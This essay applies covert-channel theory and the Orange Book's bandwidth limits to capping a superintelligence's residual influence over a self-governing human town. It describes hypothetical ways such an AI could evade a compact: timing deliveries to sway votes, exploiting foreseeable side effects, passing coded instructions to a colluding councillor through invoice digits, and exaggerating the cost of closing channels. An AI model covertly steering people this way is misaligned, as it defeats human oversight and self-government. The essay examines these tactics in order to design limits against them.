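# Bandwidth caps as a tolerance standard for unavoidable covert influence

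## What is a covert channel, and why compare one with influence?

A covert channel is a path that carries information in violation of a computer system's policy, usually through something not meant for communication. Computer scientists began studying these channels in the early 1970s, when many people ran programs on one shared machine, and came to doubt that anyone could close them all. Some settled for letting a channel stay open if it could carry little enough information in a given time. The same idea might apply to influence from a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person or institution. Such an AI might keep influencing human affairs even after it had agreed to leave them alone.

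### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service may do its job badly, which leaves wrong outputs that the customer can use as evidence for a complaint. It may also pass the data to the program's owner, which the customer will generally not notice. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

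He listed the ways he could think of for the data to escape. In the crude ones, the service keeps the data in memory until its owner calls it, writes the data into the owner's directory, or sends a message. A less visible way uses file locks. Many systems prevent programs from opening a file for writing while another program is reading it, so the service can make a file busy or free by opening and closing it, and the owner's program can try to open the file and read the result as a one or a zero. With two more files as clocks, the two programs can pass a steady stream of data without the service writing any of it down.

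A service can also leak data through its bill. The service's owner has to receive a copy, and if the service works out the amount, it can hide data in the figures. Lampson thought that a restricted form of bill would cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. The service can also signal by switching between heavy computing and heavy disk use, because any program running at the same time can detect the changes in the system's speed.

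Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other records that one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, have a proper purpose but also carry hidden data. He reserved "covert" for channels that were not intended to carry information at all, such as the load. Later usage is wider. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, follows the Defense Department in applying the term to any channel that lets a program transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. That definition also covers a busy file or a doctored bill.

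Total isolation would prevent leaks, but it would have to forbid even routine requests to the operating system, since those can leak, and a program can hardly run without them. Lampson preferred "masking", in which the customer determines everything that the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. To mask the bill, the customer computes the amount from published terms and the owner accepts or refuses it, much as firms do with purchase orders. To mask the load, the operating system must hold the service to a pattern that the customer has specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads. Because this can be inefficient, Lampson ended with a single sentence on a less demanding alternative for a customer "willing to accept some amount of leakage", which is to bound the capacity of the covert channels. A decade later the Defense Department built a tolerance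 of this sort into its criteria for secure computers, the Orange Book.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes what protection such a customer has. Suppose an old proprietary program produces the bill, and she can neither rewrite the program nor run it herself. She can check only that the amount looks roughly plausible. Her one remaining guarantee is that the total leak cannot exceed the capacity of a single bill multiplied by the number of bills. If each bill can hide ten bits, a year of monthly bills can leak at most 120 bits, which is enough for a fifteen-character password at eight bits a character but far too little for a customer database.

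### The ideal of no effect at all

Bounding a leak relaxes a stricter standard called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They modelled a system as a machine with users, internal states, commands that change the state, and outputs that each user sees. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with its commands affects what the second group can see.

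The definition comes with a test. Take any history of commands whatever, strike out every command that came from the first group, and run the rest. The second group must see exactly what it would have seen anyway. In the notation of Gligor, $w$ is a sequence of inputs that ends with one from user $Y$, and $w/X$ is the same sequence with all of $X$'s inputs removed. $X$ does not interfere with $Y$ if, for every such sequence,

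$$Y(w) = Y(w/X),$$

where $Y(w)$ is the output that $Y$ receives at the end. Because the equation has to hold for every sequence, a delay is no excuse: an input from $X$ that first shows up in $Y$'s output a thousand steps later is still interference. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file. If the commands to create, write, modify and delete it do not interfere with a certain user, then nobody's use of those commands can alter what that user reads there. If the file did not exist at the start, the system will go on telling that user that it does not exist, whatever anyone has since done.

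Goguen and Meseguer held that noninterference applied equally to computers, to systems with manual parts, and even to entirely manual systems, so the "users" could be clerks or departments. In their scheme, a security policy is a set of noninterference statements, and it can still allow some contact, such as letting two groups communicate only through one named channel. SRI, the research institute where they worked, credits the theory with giving a formal foundation to the military's rules for separating levels of secrecy.

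Real machines fall short of it, partly for physical reasons. Programs that share a processor have to take turns. At each of a series of prearranged moments, one program can run to signal a one or sleep to signal a zero. The other cannot run while the first is running, so whether it gets its turn reveals the digit. Gligor concludes that as long as programs share processors, memory and other hardware, covert channels will appear under any specification of the trusted computing base, the part of the system trusted to enforce its security policy.

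Other channels remain because removing them would be too disruptive. Unix, for example, does not allow a program to delete a directory that still holds files. A program with access to secrets can therefore add or remove a file in a suitable directory, and a program without that access can try to delete the directory and learn one bit from whether the deletion succeeds. Designers could close this channel by allowing programs to delete non-empty directories, as the older system Multics did, but existing programs may depend on the restriction.

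### Bits, entropy and capacity

A limit on leakage is usually stated in bits. The unit dates from 1948, when Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* set out how to measure information without regard to its meaning. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as the toss of a fair coin. Ten tosses give ten bits because they have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible outcomes.

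Entropy extends the measure to possibilities that are not equally likely. If they have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which one can read as the average uncertainty, in bits, before the outcome is known. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, since anyone who guesses heads will nearly always be right. For a coin with two heads it is zero.

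Suppose someone sends the results of fair coin tosses down a noisy line at a thousand ones and zeros a second, and the noise flips one symbol in a hundred. About 990 symbols arrive correctly each second, but the line delivers only 919 bits of information because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong. Shannon calculates this rate by subtracting the uncertainty about the message that remains after the signal has arrived, which here is 0.081 bits per symbol. He shows why counting correct symbols doesn't work by considering a line so noisy that the received symbols have nothing to do with the ones sent. Half of them are still correct by chance, but the receiver learns nothing about the message. The remaining uncertainty is a full bit per symbol, so the line delivers no information.

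The quantity left after this subtraction now goes by the name of mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Mutual information measures how much learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information a sender can achieve by choosing the mix of inputs. For the noisy line, the capacity is the same 919 bits a second, because an equal mix of ones and zeros is optimal. Shannon proved that with suitable coding a sender can transmit at rates up to the capacity with errors as rare as one likes, and that this is impossible at any higher rate.

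Shannon's theorem is the basis for Lampson's remark that a program can send data reliably through its effect on the machine's load, however small that effect is, as long as it is not zero. A yes/no signal that is wrong 49 times in 100 looks like noise to a casual observer, but it has a capacity of about 0.0003 bits per use. At a thousand uses a second, that adds up to some 25,000 bits a day, or about 3,000 characters of text.

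Under noninterference, nothing $X$ does can alter what $Y$ sees, so the capacity from $X$ to $Y$ is zero. Capacity above zero is a matter of degree, and one can set a limit on it. Security engineers often call Shannon capacity "bandwidth", so a "bandwidth cap" is an agreed upper limit on leakage. Gligor considers this use of "bandwidth" an abuse of terminology, because bandwidth properly describes analog signals and is measured in hertz.

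Two properties of capacity matter for influence. Capacity measures how much information a sender could send through a channel, which may be far more than the sender does send. It also doesn't depend on what the information means, so a bit that settles a war counts the same as one that settles something trivial.

### From leaking data to influencing people

Most work on covert channels concerns secrets getting out, whereas influence involves something getting in and altering what people decide. The concept of a covert channel covers both. Gligor describes an accounts program that prints signed cheques and should take instructions only from trusted staff. If the program contains hidden malicious code, an untrusted user elsewhere on the system can signal to that code through a covert channel and control which cheques it prints. This damages integrity, the assurance that only the proper people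 shape a decision, even though no secret has escaped.

A self-governing humanity that lived beside a superintelligence would have a similar interest. Proposals for formal agreements between people and AI systems already exist. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) argues that one-sided control gives capable AI systems a reason to deceive their makers, and proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that treats both sides as rational agents who can gain from cooperating. A compact is an agreement of this general type between humanity and a superintelligence, with obligations on both. It might require the superintelligence to leave alone a human domain, meaning the people, institutions and decisions that the compact reserves to human government.

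Research on "low impact" AI gives reason to doubt that a superintelligence could meet that obligation in full. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) observe that everything an AI does or fails to do has some physical effect on the future, and that these effects compound, though most do not matter. Their example is an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, partly for that reason picks the other candidate, and tips the result. Armstrong and Levinstein would not call this a high impact, because many other small events could have swung such an election. They ask instead which changes could have been predicted beforehand. That test is sensible for an AI that cannot foresee how breakfast will affect a vote. A superintelligence might foresee much more, and for it the choice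 of breakfast could be a usable channel.

More ordinary contact would have larger effects. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) considers an AI that can only give advice, and even that advice can make the person who takes it more reliant on the AI. The superintelligence's mere presence might also influence people, since they would make their plans knowing it was there.

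Residual influence is whatever influence remains after people and the superintelligence have stopped all they can without giving up too much. The parties to a compact could set the permitted amount at zero, which would write noninterference into a treaty. Nobody would have to argue about quantities, because any detected influence would be a breach. But if some influence is unavoidable, the superintelligence is in breach from the first day, and people cannot use the rule to tell a trivial breach from a grave one. The parties could instead follow Lampson's approach, which is to accept a measured amount and cap it.

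A cap requires more than a ban does, starting with a way to measure influence. *Low impact agency* (2023) divides the problem of defining a small impact into choosing a baseline course of events for comparison, a measure of which differences count, and a model to predict them. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. For units, related work already draws on information theory. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures an agent's potential influence by the channel capacity from its actions to future states. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* notes that the researcher Andrew Critch uses mutual information to define "infiltration" across the boundary of a living thing.

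A bandwidth cap is useful only if some influence really cannot be removed. Where people can easily close a path, they should, because a cap would permit leakage that they could have prevented. The hard cases will resemble the Unix directory more than the shared processor. Somebody could close these channels, but only with some loss of usefulness, and the parties may disagree about how much loss is involved. A superintelligence that gained from such a channel would have a motive to exaggerate the loss.

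## Why did the Orange Book accept some leaks?

The Department of Defense (1985) accepted some leaks because closing all of them would have slowed the work of legitimate users. It gave this reason in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The department first published the criteria in August 1983 and made them a military standard, with some changes, in December 1985. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the differences between the two editions, lists no change to the guideline on covert channels, so the guideline's limits appear to date from 1983.

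The Orange Book was a rating scheme for commercial operating systems. A manufacturer submitted a product to the National Computer Security Center, whose evaluators placed it in a class from D (lowest) to A1 (highest). The upper classes suited "multilevel" machines, which hold data at several levels of secrecy and serve users who are not all cleared to see everything. On such a machine, the trusted computing base keeps a secrecy label on each file and stops a program that is working with Top Secret data from writing to a file that a user with a lower clearance could read. A malicious program can use a covert channel to get around that rule.

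### Limits of 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second

In the Orange Book's guideline on covert channels, the Department of Defense called any rate above 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It did not think a system should be called "secure" if secrets could leak as fast as a common device normally put out data. It considered channels slower than 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also asked that, wherever possible, administrators be able to audit any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

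These three numbers divide channels into four bands. The middle column shows how much text a channel could leak in a day at full speed, assuming eight bits per character.

| Maximum rate (bits per second) | Possible leak in a day | Position under the guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Up to 1,080 characters | Acceptable in most settings, with no request for audit |
| 0.1 to 1 | Up to 10,800 characters | Acceptable in most settings, but administrators should be able to audit it |
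| 1 to 100 | Up to 1.08 million characters | Tolerable where removal is impractical, and administrators should be able to audit it |
| Above 100 | More than 1.08 million characters | "High": a multilevel system should not contain it |

The department tolerated slow channels because it observed that every multilevel system has some whose existence is "deeply ingrained in the system design". For many types of channel, pushing the rate below a certain point also slows the machine for everyone else, so the designer has to trade speed against secrecy. The department turned to auditing for channels that were too fast to ignore but could not be slowed without hurting performance too much. Recording a channel's use need not hurt performance, and it gives administrators a chance to notice a serious leak and deal with it through their own procedures.

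The upper limit compares the channel with a computer terminal, and the lower one reflects what engineers could practically achieve. Neither depends on what a leak might do, and Gligor later conceded that no specific policy justified the values. A compact could still use the same reasoning by setting a ceiling at a rate that nobody could defend and requiring influence to be kept as far below it as is practical. For influence, the equivalent of the terminal might be an official adviser. If a superintelligence promised to stay out of human government but swayed it as much as an acknowledged adviser would, few people would say it was keeping its promise.

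The limits were also only advisory. The guideline uses the word "should", whereas the binding rules use "shall". Those rules require the developer to look for channels and estimate their rates, but they set no maximum rate. A product with a channel of 5 bits per second could therefore still earn a high rating if its developer had found and properly documented the channel.

### Which systems needed a search

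The Orange Book required a search for covert channels starting at class B2, and the requirement grew stricter in the two classes above it. The criteria distinguish storage channels, in which one program reads what another has written, from timing channels, in which one program varies its use of a shared resource and another detects the resulting change in response time.

| Class | Channels the developer had to look for | Required method |
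|---|---|---|
| C1, C2, B1 | None | None |
| B2 | Storage channels | A thorough search, with a measurement or engineering estimate of each channel's maximum rate |
| B3 | Storage and timing channels | As for B2 |
| A1 | Storage and timing channels | As for B2, using formal methods |

From B2 upwards, the system also had to be able to record events that a program might use to exploit a storage channel. Where audit could not detect the use of a known storage channel, the developer had to state the channel's rate in the documentation. B3 added an alarm that notified the security administrator when suspicious events passed a threshold. According to *DoD Standard 5200.28*, the 1985 edition strengthened this rule by requiring the system to stop the events by the least disruptive means if they continued. A B3 developer had to find timing channels and estimate their rates, but none of the classes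 required the system to audit their use.

The lower classes had no such duties. Gligor explains that a search would have been pointless in division C, because systems in that division let users decide who may read their files. A malicious program running on a user's behalf has the same freedom, so it can hand over the files through an ordinary request to the operating system, without a covert channel. Gligor also leaves out channels that only security administrators could exploit, since administrators have easier ways to leak secrets and the organisation has to trust them anyway.

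The same reasoning applies to a compact. A limit on a superintelligence's covert influence would achieve little if the superintelligence could get the same result by openly lobbying a parliament. The compact would need firm rules about open contact before it would be worth measuring the covert influence that gets around them.

### Finding the channels and estimating their rates

The criteria gave little guidance on how to search for covert channels. Gligor's manual, NCSC-TG-030, supplied a procedure in which the developer finds the channels, estimates how fast each could carry data, and then, depending on the rate, closes it, slows it, makes it auditable or ignores it.

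To search for channels, the analyst first lists the shared variables inside the trusted computing base that programs can affect, such as the number of free entries in a table. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file. For each variable, the analyst notes which system calls can alter it and which can reveal its value. A call that alters a variable and a call that reveals it together make a potential channel.

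Many potential channels are useless to a spy. Gligor gives examples from Secure Xenix, a high-security version of Unix. The call that starts a new process changes the table of open files only by raising a counter in an existing entry, and a receiver cannot read a signal from that. The call that creates a file, however, takes up a new entry, so a sender can use it to fill the table, and a receiver can detect this by trying to open a file.

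Evaluators had to be able to repeat the search for covert channels, so Gligor ruled out improvised and undocumented methods. The criteria did not require reading the source code at B2, but he recommended it because a search of manuals and informal specifications can miss channels.

To estimate the maximum rate, the analyst assumes that there is no noise and that the sender and receiver have the machine to themselves, lose no time synchronising, and use the fastest calls available. On a busy machine, other programs can cut the rate by as much as 75%, but the analyst cannot count on this because the load varies.

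### A worked example: the inode table

One of Gligor's examples is a channel in Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2 computer. Unix describes each file in a record called an inode, and the operating system keeps the inodes in use in a table of limited size. To send a one, the sender makes sure the table is full, so the receiver fails when it tries to open a file. To send a zero, the sender leaves an entry free, and the receiver succeeds.

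Gligor first estimates the rate with a simple formula, which divides one bit by the average time needed to send it:

$$B = \frac{1}{T_s + T_r + 2T_{cs}}.$$

Here $T_s$ is the time the sender takes to set the table, $T_r$ is the time the receiver takes to read it and tidy up, and $T_{cs}$ is the time the processor takes to switch from one program to the other, which it does twice for each bit.

On this machine it takes 12 milliseconds to open a file and 0.2 milliseconds to close one. The sender does nothing if the next digit is the same as the last. Changing from one to zero means closing a file, and changing from zero to one means opening a file. If all four combinations are equally common, the average is

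$$T_s = \frac{0 + 0.2 + 0 + 12}{4} = 3.05 \text{ ms}.$$

The receiver spends 12 milliseconds trying to open a file for every digit. Half the time it succeeds and must spend another 0.2 milliseconds closing the file, so $T_r$ is 12.1 milliseconds. Each switch between programs takes 3 milliseconds. The rate is therefore

$$B = \frac{1000}{3.05 + 12.1 + 6} = \frac{1000}{21.15} \approx 47.3 \text{ bits per second}.$$

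This rate is less than half what the Department of Defense called "high", but 47 times what it found acceptable in most settings. In a day the channel could leak about 510,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel.

To slow the channel to 1 bit per second, the designer has to add about 979 milliseconds of delay per bit, so that each bit takes 1,000 milliseconds instead of 21.15. To slow it to 1 bit every 10 seconds, the rate at which auditing is no longer recommended under the guideline, the designer has to add nearly 10 seconds per bit.

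The channel described earlier, in which a program learns a bit by trying to delete a Unix directory, is already slow. A failed deletion took about 3 seconds on the same machine, and the formula gives roughly 0.57 bits per second. Under the guideline, that channel would be acceptable in most settings but should still be auditable.

The simple formula assumes that the sender uses ones and zeros equally often. A clever sender would favour whichever digits are quicker to send. For this reason Gligor prefers a method by Jonathan Millen, which counts the different messages that fit into a given time. Let $F(t)$ be the number of messages lasting exactly $t$ milliseconds that can start when the table is full, and $S(t)$ the number that can start when it has space. From a full table, a one takes 18 milliseconds and a zero takes 18.4. From a table with space, a zero takes 18.2 and a one takes 30. So

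$$F(t) = F(t-18) + S(t-18.4), \qquad S(t) = S(t-18.2) + F(t-30).$$

Both counts grow in proportion to $x^t$ for some number $x$, and substituting this into the equations gives

$$(1 - x^{-18})(1 - x^{-18.2}) = x^{-48.4}.$$

The solution is $x \approx 1.0336$, and the capacity is $1000 \log_2 x$, or about 47.6 bits per second. The best code gains the sender almost nothing here because three of the four times are nearly equal.

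The choice of method matters much more once the designer adds delays. Designers usually want to delay only failed attempts to open a file, because ordinary programs seldom meet a full table and will hardly notice the delay. If half the digits are ones, a delay of about 1.96 seconds on each failure brings the average down to 1 bit per second. But a sender can avoid most of the waiting by choosing a code in which only about three digits in a hundred are ones. With the same delay, Millen's method gives that sender about 2.5 bits per second. To hold the rate to 1 bit per second against the best code, the designer needs a delay of about 6.3 seconds on each failure.

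The same problem would be more serious for a limit on influence. An estimate based on a sender's usual behavior can be far too low if the sender adapts to the limit, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at adapting.

These calculations also treat each channel separately. If a system has twenty channels of 0.9 bits per second, each is below the 1-bit limit, but a sender who could use them all at once would get 18 bits per second. The criteria did not require developers to add channels together, although Gligor advised them to consider it. A rate limit also does not normally apply to channels that pass a fixed amount of data and then cease to exist, but he thought they needed analysis if the amount was large. A compact that capped influence path by path would leave both gaps open, so it would also need a cap on the total.

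### Closing, slowing, auditing or ignoring

Gligor reads the guideline as a sequence of steps. The developer should close any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second if possible. Otherwise, the developer should try to slow the channel to 1 bit per second or less, and should make it auditable if it still exceeds 0.1 bits per second. Channels slower than 0.1 bits per second need no action.

Closing a channel usually means that programs stop sharing something. The operating system can give each level of secrecy its own fixed portion of memory, so that a program at one level cannot use up memory that another level needs. Some portions will then stand idle while others are full. On a machine with several processors, the system can close some timing channels by running programs together only if they have the same level of secrecy. In the worst case, every waiting program has a different level,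 and all but one of the processors sit idle. Other separations have little effect on speed. In Unix System V, for example, programs can exchange data through named objects, and designers can divide those names by level. The operator can also close Lampson's leak through the bill fairly easily, by setting fixed limits on what each user may consume or by producing separate accounts for each level.

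When a channel has to stay open, the designer can slow it with delays, as in the inode example, or add noise. One source of noise is random process numbers. Many operating systems number new processes in sequence, so a receiver can start two processes and check for a gap between their numbers. A gap means that another process started in between. A sender can therefore signal a 1 by starting a process and a 0 by not starting one. Gligor puts the rate of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. If the operating system picks unused numbers at random instead, a gap reveals very little. This can reduce the rate to a negligible level with little effect on performance.

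Fuzzy time counters timing channels by denying the receiver the accurate clock it needs to detect a signal in the system's response time. The operating system can withhold the real time and give each program only a virtual time that depends on the program's own activity. It then randomly varies the relation between virtual and real time, so the receiver cannot work out one from the other. Gligor reports that this slowed a VAX, a common minicomputer of the period, by only 5 to 6%.

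These techniques bear on the department's argument from cost. A better method may make a channel less costly to slow, and a tolerance based on the old cost then has no justification. A faster computer, on the other hand, runs the same channel faster, which is one reason Gligor advised designers to make their delays adjustable. If a compact tolerated some influence because of the cost of removing it, the parties would need to review that tolerance from time to time, in case the cost had fallen or the channel had grown.

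Audit is for channels that remain too fast. The criteria require only that the system be able to record the use of storage channels, so an administrator may leave recording off, and even complete records can be hard to interpret. For channels that developers slow down, the criteria require evidence that the methods work. An engineering estimate of the bandwidth is enough before a channel is slowed, but Gligor holds that the developer must measure the actual rate afterwards.

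### What became of the limits

The bandwidth limits did not last as a general standard. Gligor's manual already leaves them to the officials who approve a system for use in a particular place, because those officials know what data it will hold. Satellite images and encryption keys, his two examples, need very different limits.

In product evaluation, the Orange Book gave way to the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard whose first version appeared in the 1990s. It replaces the single ranked set of classes with a catalogue of requirements. Many come in graded versions, with blanks for whoever writes a product's specification to fill in. For example, one requirement makes leftover data in a reused resource unavailable to the next user, and the writer can apply it to a chosen list of objects or to all of them. The information flow requirements are graded too, so their strictness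 depends on what the writer selects.

ISO/IEC published a new edition of the same standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May 2026. Certification schemes take time to follow such changes. IPA, which handles certification in Japan, has kept accepting some applications under version 3.1, which preceded the 2022 text, because replacement product profiles were late.

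The old concern with rates is easiest to see in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue for US federal agencies from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its control SC-31, an organisation looks for covert storage or timing channels, or both, and estimates the maximum rate of each. An optional addition is to reduce those rates to a set maximum. The Orange Book gave numbers, but NIST leaves each organisation to fill in its own "organization-defined values". The reason for accepting some leakage has hardly changed since 1983. NIST notes that covert channels, especially timing channels, usually can't be eliminated completely "without significant performance impacts".

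Another optional addition is to measure the channels while the system is in normal use, which the Orange Book did not call for. NIST warns that the rate there may differ a good deal from the rate in a laboratory. It says that the measurement helps an organisation work out how much can leak before its work is harmed. This bases the limit on damage, whereas the Department of Defense had based it on the speed of a terminal.

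Agencies have to choose to add SC-31, because it belongs to none of NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an online copy of the control. NIST's catalogue also does not apply to national security systems, the Orange Book's main concern, unless the officials in charge of them approve.

An agency that sets the bandwidth limit NIST leaves open can judge what its data are worth, and it suffers the loss if it chooses badly. People would be in a weaker position under a compact, because they would have to agree on the limit with the superintelligence whose influence it was meant to restrict.

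## What is the channel between a superintelligence and a human domain?

The parties would have to identify the channel before they could agree on a limit for it. Most parts of a covert channel in a computer have a counterpart in human affairs.

A superintelligence might, for example, run a factory across the river from a self-governing town. It buys water and electricity from the town and sells it medicines and machine parts. Their agreement allows this trade but requires the superintelligence to leave elections, laws and the budget to the townspeople. Cutting off all contact would be safer, but as Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) observe in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, it would also give up the benefits.

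| Part | In a computer | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | A program that varies its use of a shared resource | The superintelligence |
| Receiver | A program that observes the resource | Voters, councillors and officials |
| Medium | File locks, table entries, processor time | Prices, delivery dates, the river, the labour market |
| Noise | Other programs that use the same resource | Weather, other traders, local quarrels |
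| Policy | Rules on which levels may exchange information | The compact |
| Forbidden direction | From secret to public, or from untrusted to trusted | From the superintelligence to the town's government |

The receiver fits least well. In Gligor's examples the two programs work together using a code set beforehand, and the receiver is designed to pick up the message. The townspeople have made no such arrangement. Suppose the medicines arrive two days late in the week before a vote on the water tariff. The voters are annoyed with the council, and a few of them vote differently without having decoded anything.

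Information theory can still handle this case if the town's conduct is treated as the channel's output. The more an observer could learn about the superintelligence's actions by watching only the town, the more closely the town's conduct depends on the superintelligence's choices. There could also be a real accomplice, such as a councillor who hoped for favours and agreed on a code with the superintelligence. The last digits of an invoice would then be enough to carry instructions.

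### Secrecy and integrity

The Orange Book was mainly about secrecy. An integrity policy forbids information flow from a less trusted level to a more trusted one. Such a flow occurs when an outsider controls the cheques in Gligor's accounts program.

Influence on the town is also an integrity problem. The superintelligence is far more capable than anyone on the council, but it is on the less trusted side of the boundary because trust here depends on who has the authority to shape a decision. If the compact reserved a decision to the town, sending the council many excellent arguments would still violate the policy.

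Secrecy can supplement a cap on influence, because the superintelligence needs to know who is undecided and what bothers them to swing a vote. The town could make steering harder by keeping its medical records and council papers private, though a superintelligence could probably infer a good deal from the orders it fills. The parties might therefore restrict information in both directions, but the cap applies only to what enters the town.

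### Which influence is authorised

A channel is covert only relative to a policy. Gligor illustrates this with two policies for the same operating system. One bars two programs from communicating in either direction. The other lets the first program send messages to the second if the second has a high enough clearance. Some paths that are covert under the stricter policy are authorised under the looser one. Similarly, a price offer from the superintelligence would breach a compact that forbade all contact, but would be allowed under one that permitted trade.

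The parties could therefore stop influence from counting as covert by authorising it. Gligor warns that this approach has limits, because some covert channels exist under any policy that restricts the flow of information. Permission to sell medicines doesn't include permission to use the delivery date to sway a vote, just as a customer who agrees to receive Lampson's bill has not agreed to the data hidden in it.

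A rule about the superintelligence's conduct is easier to check than one about its motives. If the parties permitted any delivery that it did not time for political effect, the town would have to know its reasons to apply the rule. A conduct rule could require the superintelligence to sell from a published price list, deliver on the first Monday of the month, and answer technical questions only about goods it has sold. Such rules would be too rigid in an epidemic, when the town would want medicines at once. The town would then have to allow the superintelligence some discretion, and therefore some residual influence.

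Advice needs its own rule. If the council asks the superintelligence to compare two designs for a waterworks, the answer will influence the decision, as the council intended. The parties have to decide whether a request is enough to authorise influence, on which subjects, and who may make the request. Otherwise a single councillor could open any subject to the superintelligence's influence by asking a question.

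### Steering

The most obvious kind of influence is conduct that the superintelligence varies to steer the town. *The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957) measures influence among people in a way that suits this case. A's power over B is the probability that B does something if A acts, minus the probability that B does it if A does not. In one example, the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the President calls for it on television and a 0.1 chance otherwise, so the President's power over the Senate is 0.3. Dahl also requires that the act come before the response and that the two parties have some connection.

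Suppose the town's new water tariff has a 55% chance of passing if the medicines arrive on time and a 48% chance if they are late. By delaying them, the superintelligence lowers the tariff's chances by 7 percentage points. Dahl's measure does not depend on intent, so the figure would be the same if a flood at the works had caused the delay.

### Side effects

Much of the superintelligence's influence would be unintended. If the works hires electricians, wages rise and the council may have to cut other spending to keep its own staff. People also draw conclusions from what the superintelligence does. A merchant who notices it storing more water than usual may guess that it expects a drought and buy grain. Oberman leaves this sort of response out of his model of an AI adviser. His example is a driver who hears a recommended turn, infers there is traffic ahead, and takes a different route instead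 of following the advice.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes side effects that an AI can avoid from effects that its task requires. A robot told to cross a room quickly may break a vase it could have walked around, whereas a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. The superintelligence could easily avoid some of its effects on the town, for instance by not hiring all the electricians in the same month. But it cannot buy large amounts of electricity without affecting the price, and such effects would count as residual influence if the town wanted to keep the trade.

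A sender with enough foresight can use a side effect to steer events. Suppose the superintelligence can run the works on either of two schedules at the same cost, and foresees that one will raise unemployment just before an election. It can favour a candidate by choosing between the schedules, and an outsider could not tell this from an innocent choice. A limit on capacity has an advantage here over a rule about motives, because capacity depends on how far the schedule could affect the town, whatever the superintelligence's reasons are.

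### Anticipated reactions

People may also act differently because they expect the superintelligence to react. The council might drop a plan to tax river water for fear that the works will move and take its trade elsewhere. The superintelligence has sent no signal and may not know about the plan.

Political scientists call this the "rule of anticipated reactions". *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) takes the term from Carl Friedrich and gives the example of a President who submits only bills that a majority in Congress will probably like. Congress passes all of them, so the President looks powerful on the record, but he has trimmed his proposals to suit Congress. An observer who looked for clashes between the town and the superintelligence could make a similar mistake, because there would be none and the council would appear to govern freely.

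Dahl's measure does not capture this influence because it requires the act to come first, and the council is responding to an act that has not happened and may never happen. Dahl noticed a related problem in voting records, which he called the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes no position, guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way would rank among the most powerful members, even though the Senate is influencing him. To detect a chameleon, a researcher has to know what senators did before the vote, and Dahl thought such evidence would rarely exist. The town could create some by recording which proposals its councillors abandon and why.

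Greer's *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters* examines why Gary, Indiana, a city in a comparable position, had been unable to solve its water pollution problem. Gary had 175,000 people, and the country's largest integrated steelworks dominated its economy. In a city like that, an official might shelve a strict rule without ever being threatened, because everyone knows what the main employer could do.

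The council's fears may also be mistaken. Bachrach and Baratz suggest a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases where someone grudgingly does what he thinks another person wants, then learns that he misread the other's wishes or that the other never meant to punish him. A superintelligence could therefore prevent the tax by its presence alone, even if it did not mind the tax.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this power. Bachrach and Baratz would not, because they require that interests conflict, that the weaker party complies out of fear of a sanction, and that the stronger party's expectations are clearly communicated. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) takes up the dispute over whether someone who gets what they want without trying is powerful or merely lucky. Oberman defines a person's power as what they can secure no matter what the adviser chooses to say, so an adviser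 that could mislead them reduces their power even if it never misleads them. By analogy, the town loses some power as soon as it depends on a supplier that could leave.

The town has given up a tax it wanted, whatever the right word for that is. It would be odd to call this a breach by the superintelligence, which has done nothing. But the superintelligence could reduce this kind of influence by announcing how it would respond to a tax and then keeping its word.

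### A presence that never varies

Now suppose the superintelligence follows fixed terms exactly. It sells the same goods at the same prices on the same day every month, whatever the town does. Someone watching the town can learn nothing about the superintelligence's choices, because it makes none. In Shannon's terms, the input has no entropy. If the superintelligence also cannot depart from the terms, the channel's capacity is zero.

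The town may nevertheless have changed completely. The chance that the council builds a hospital this year might have been 60% if there had never been a superintelligence, but only 25% now that cheap medicines always arrive. Workshops that depend on parts from across the river may have replaced farms, and ambitious teenagers may study whatever the works needs. A cap on capacity would not restrict any of these changes, however low the parties set it.

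This is the main way the comparison with computers fails. Capacity measures what a sender can convey by varying its behaviour, so it doesn't include the influence a sender has merely by being present. Even noninterference, the strictest of the computer standards, doesn't cover that influence, because Goguen and Meseguer's test removes one group's commands but keeps the group among the machine's users. The omission hardly matters for computers, since an ordinary program doesn't make different plans because it knows that another program is present, but people do change their plans when they know someone else is there.

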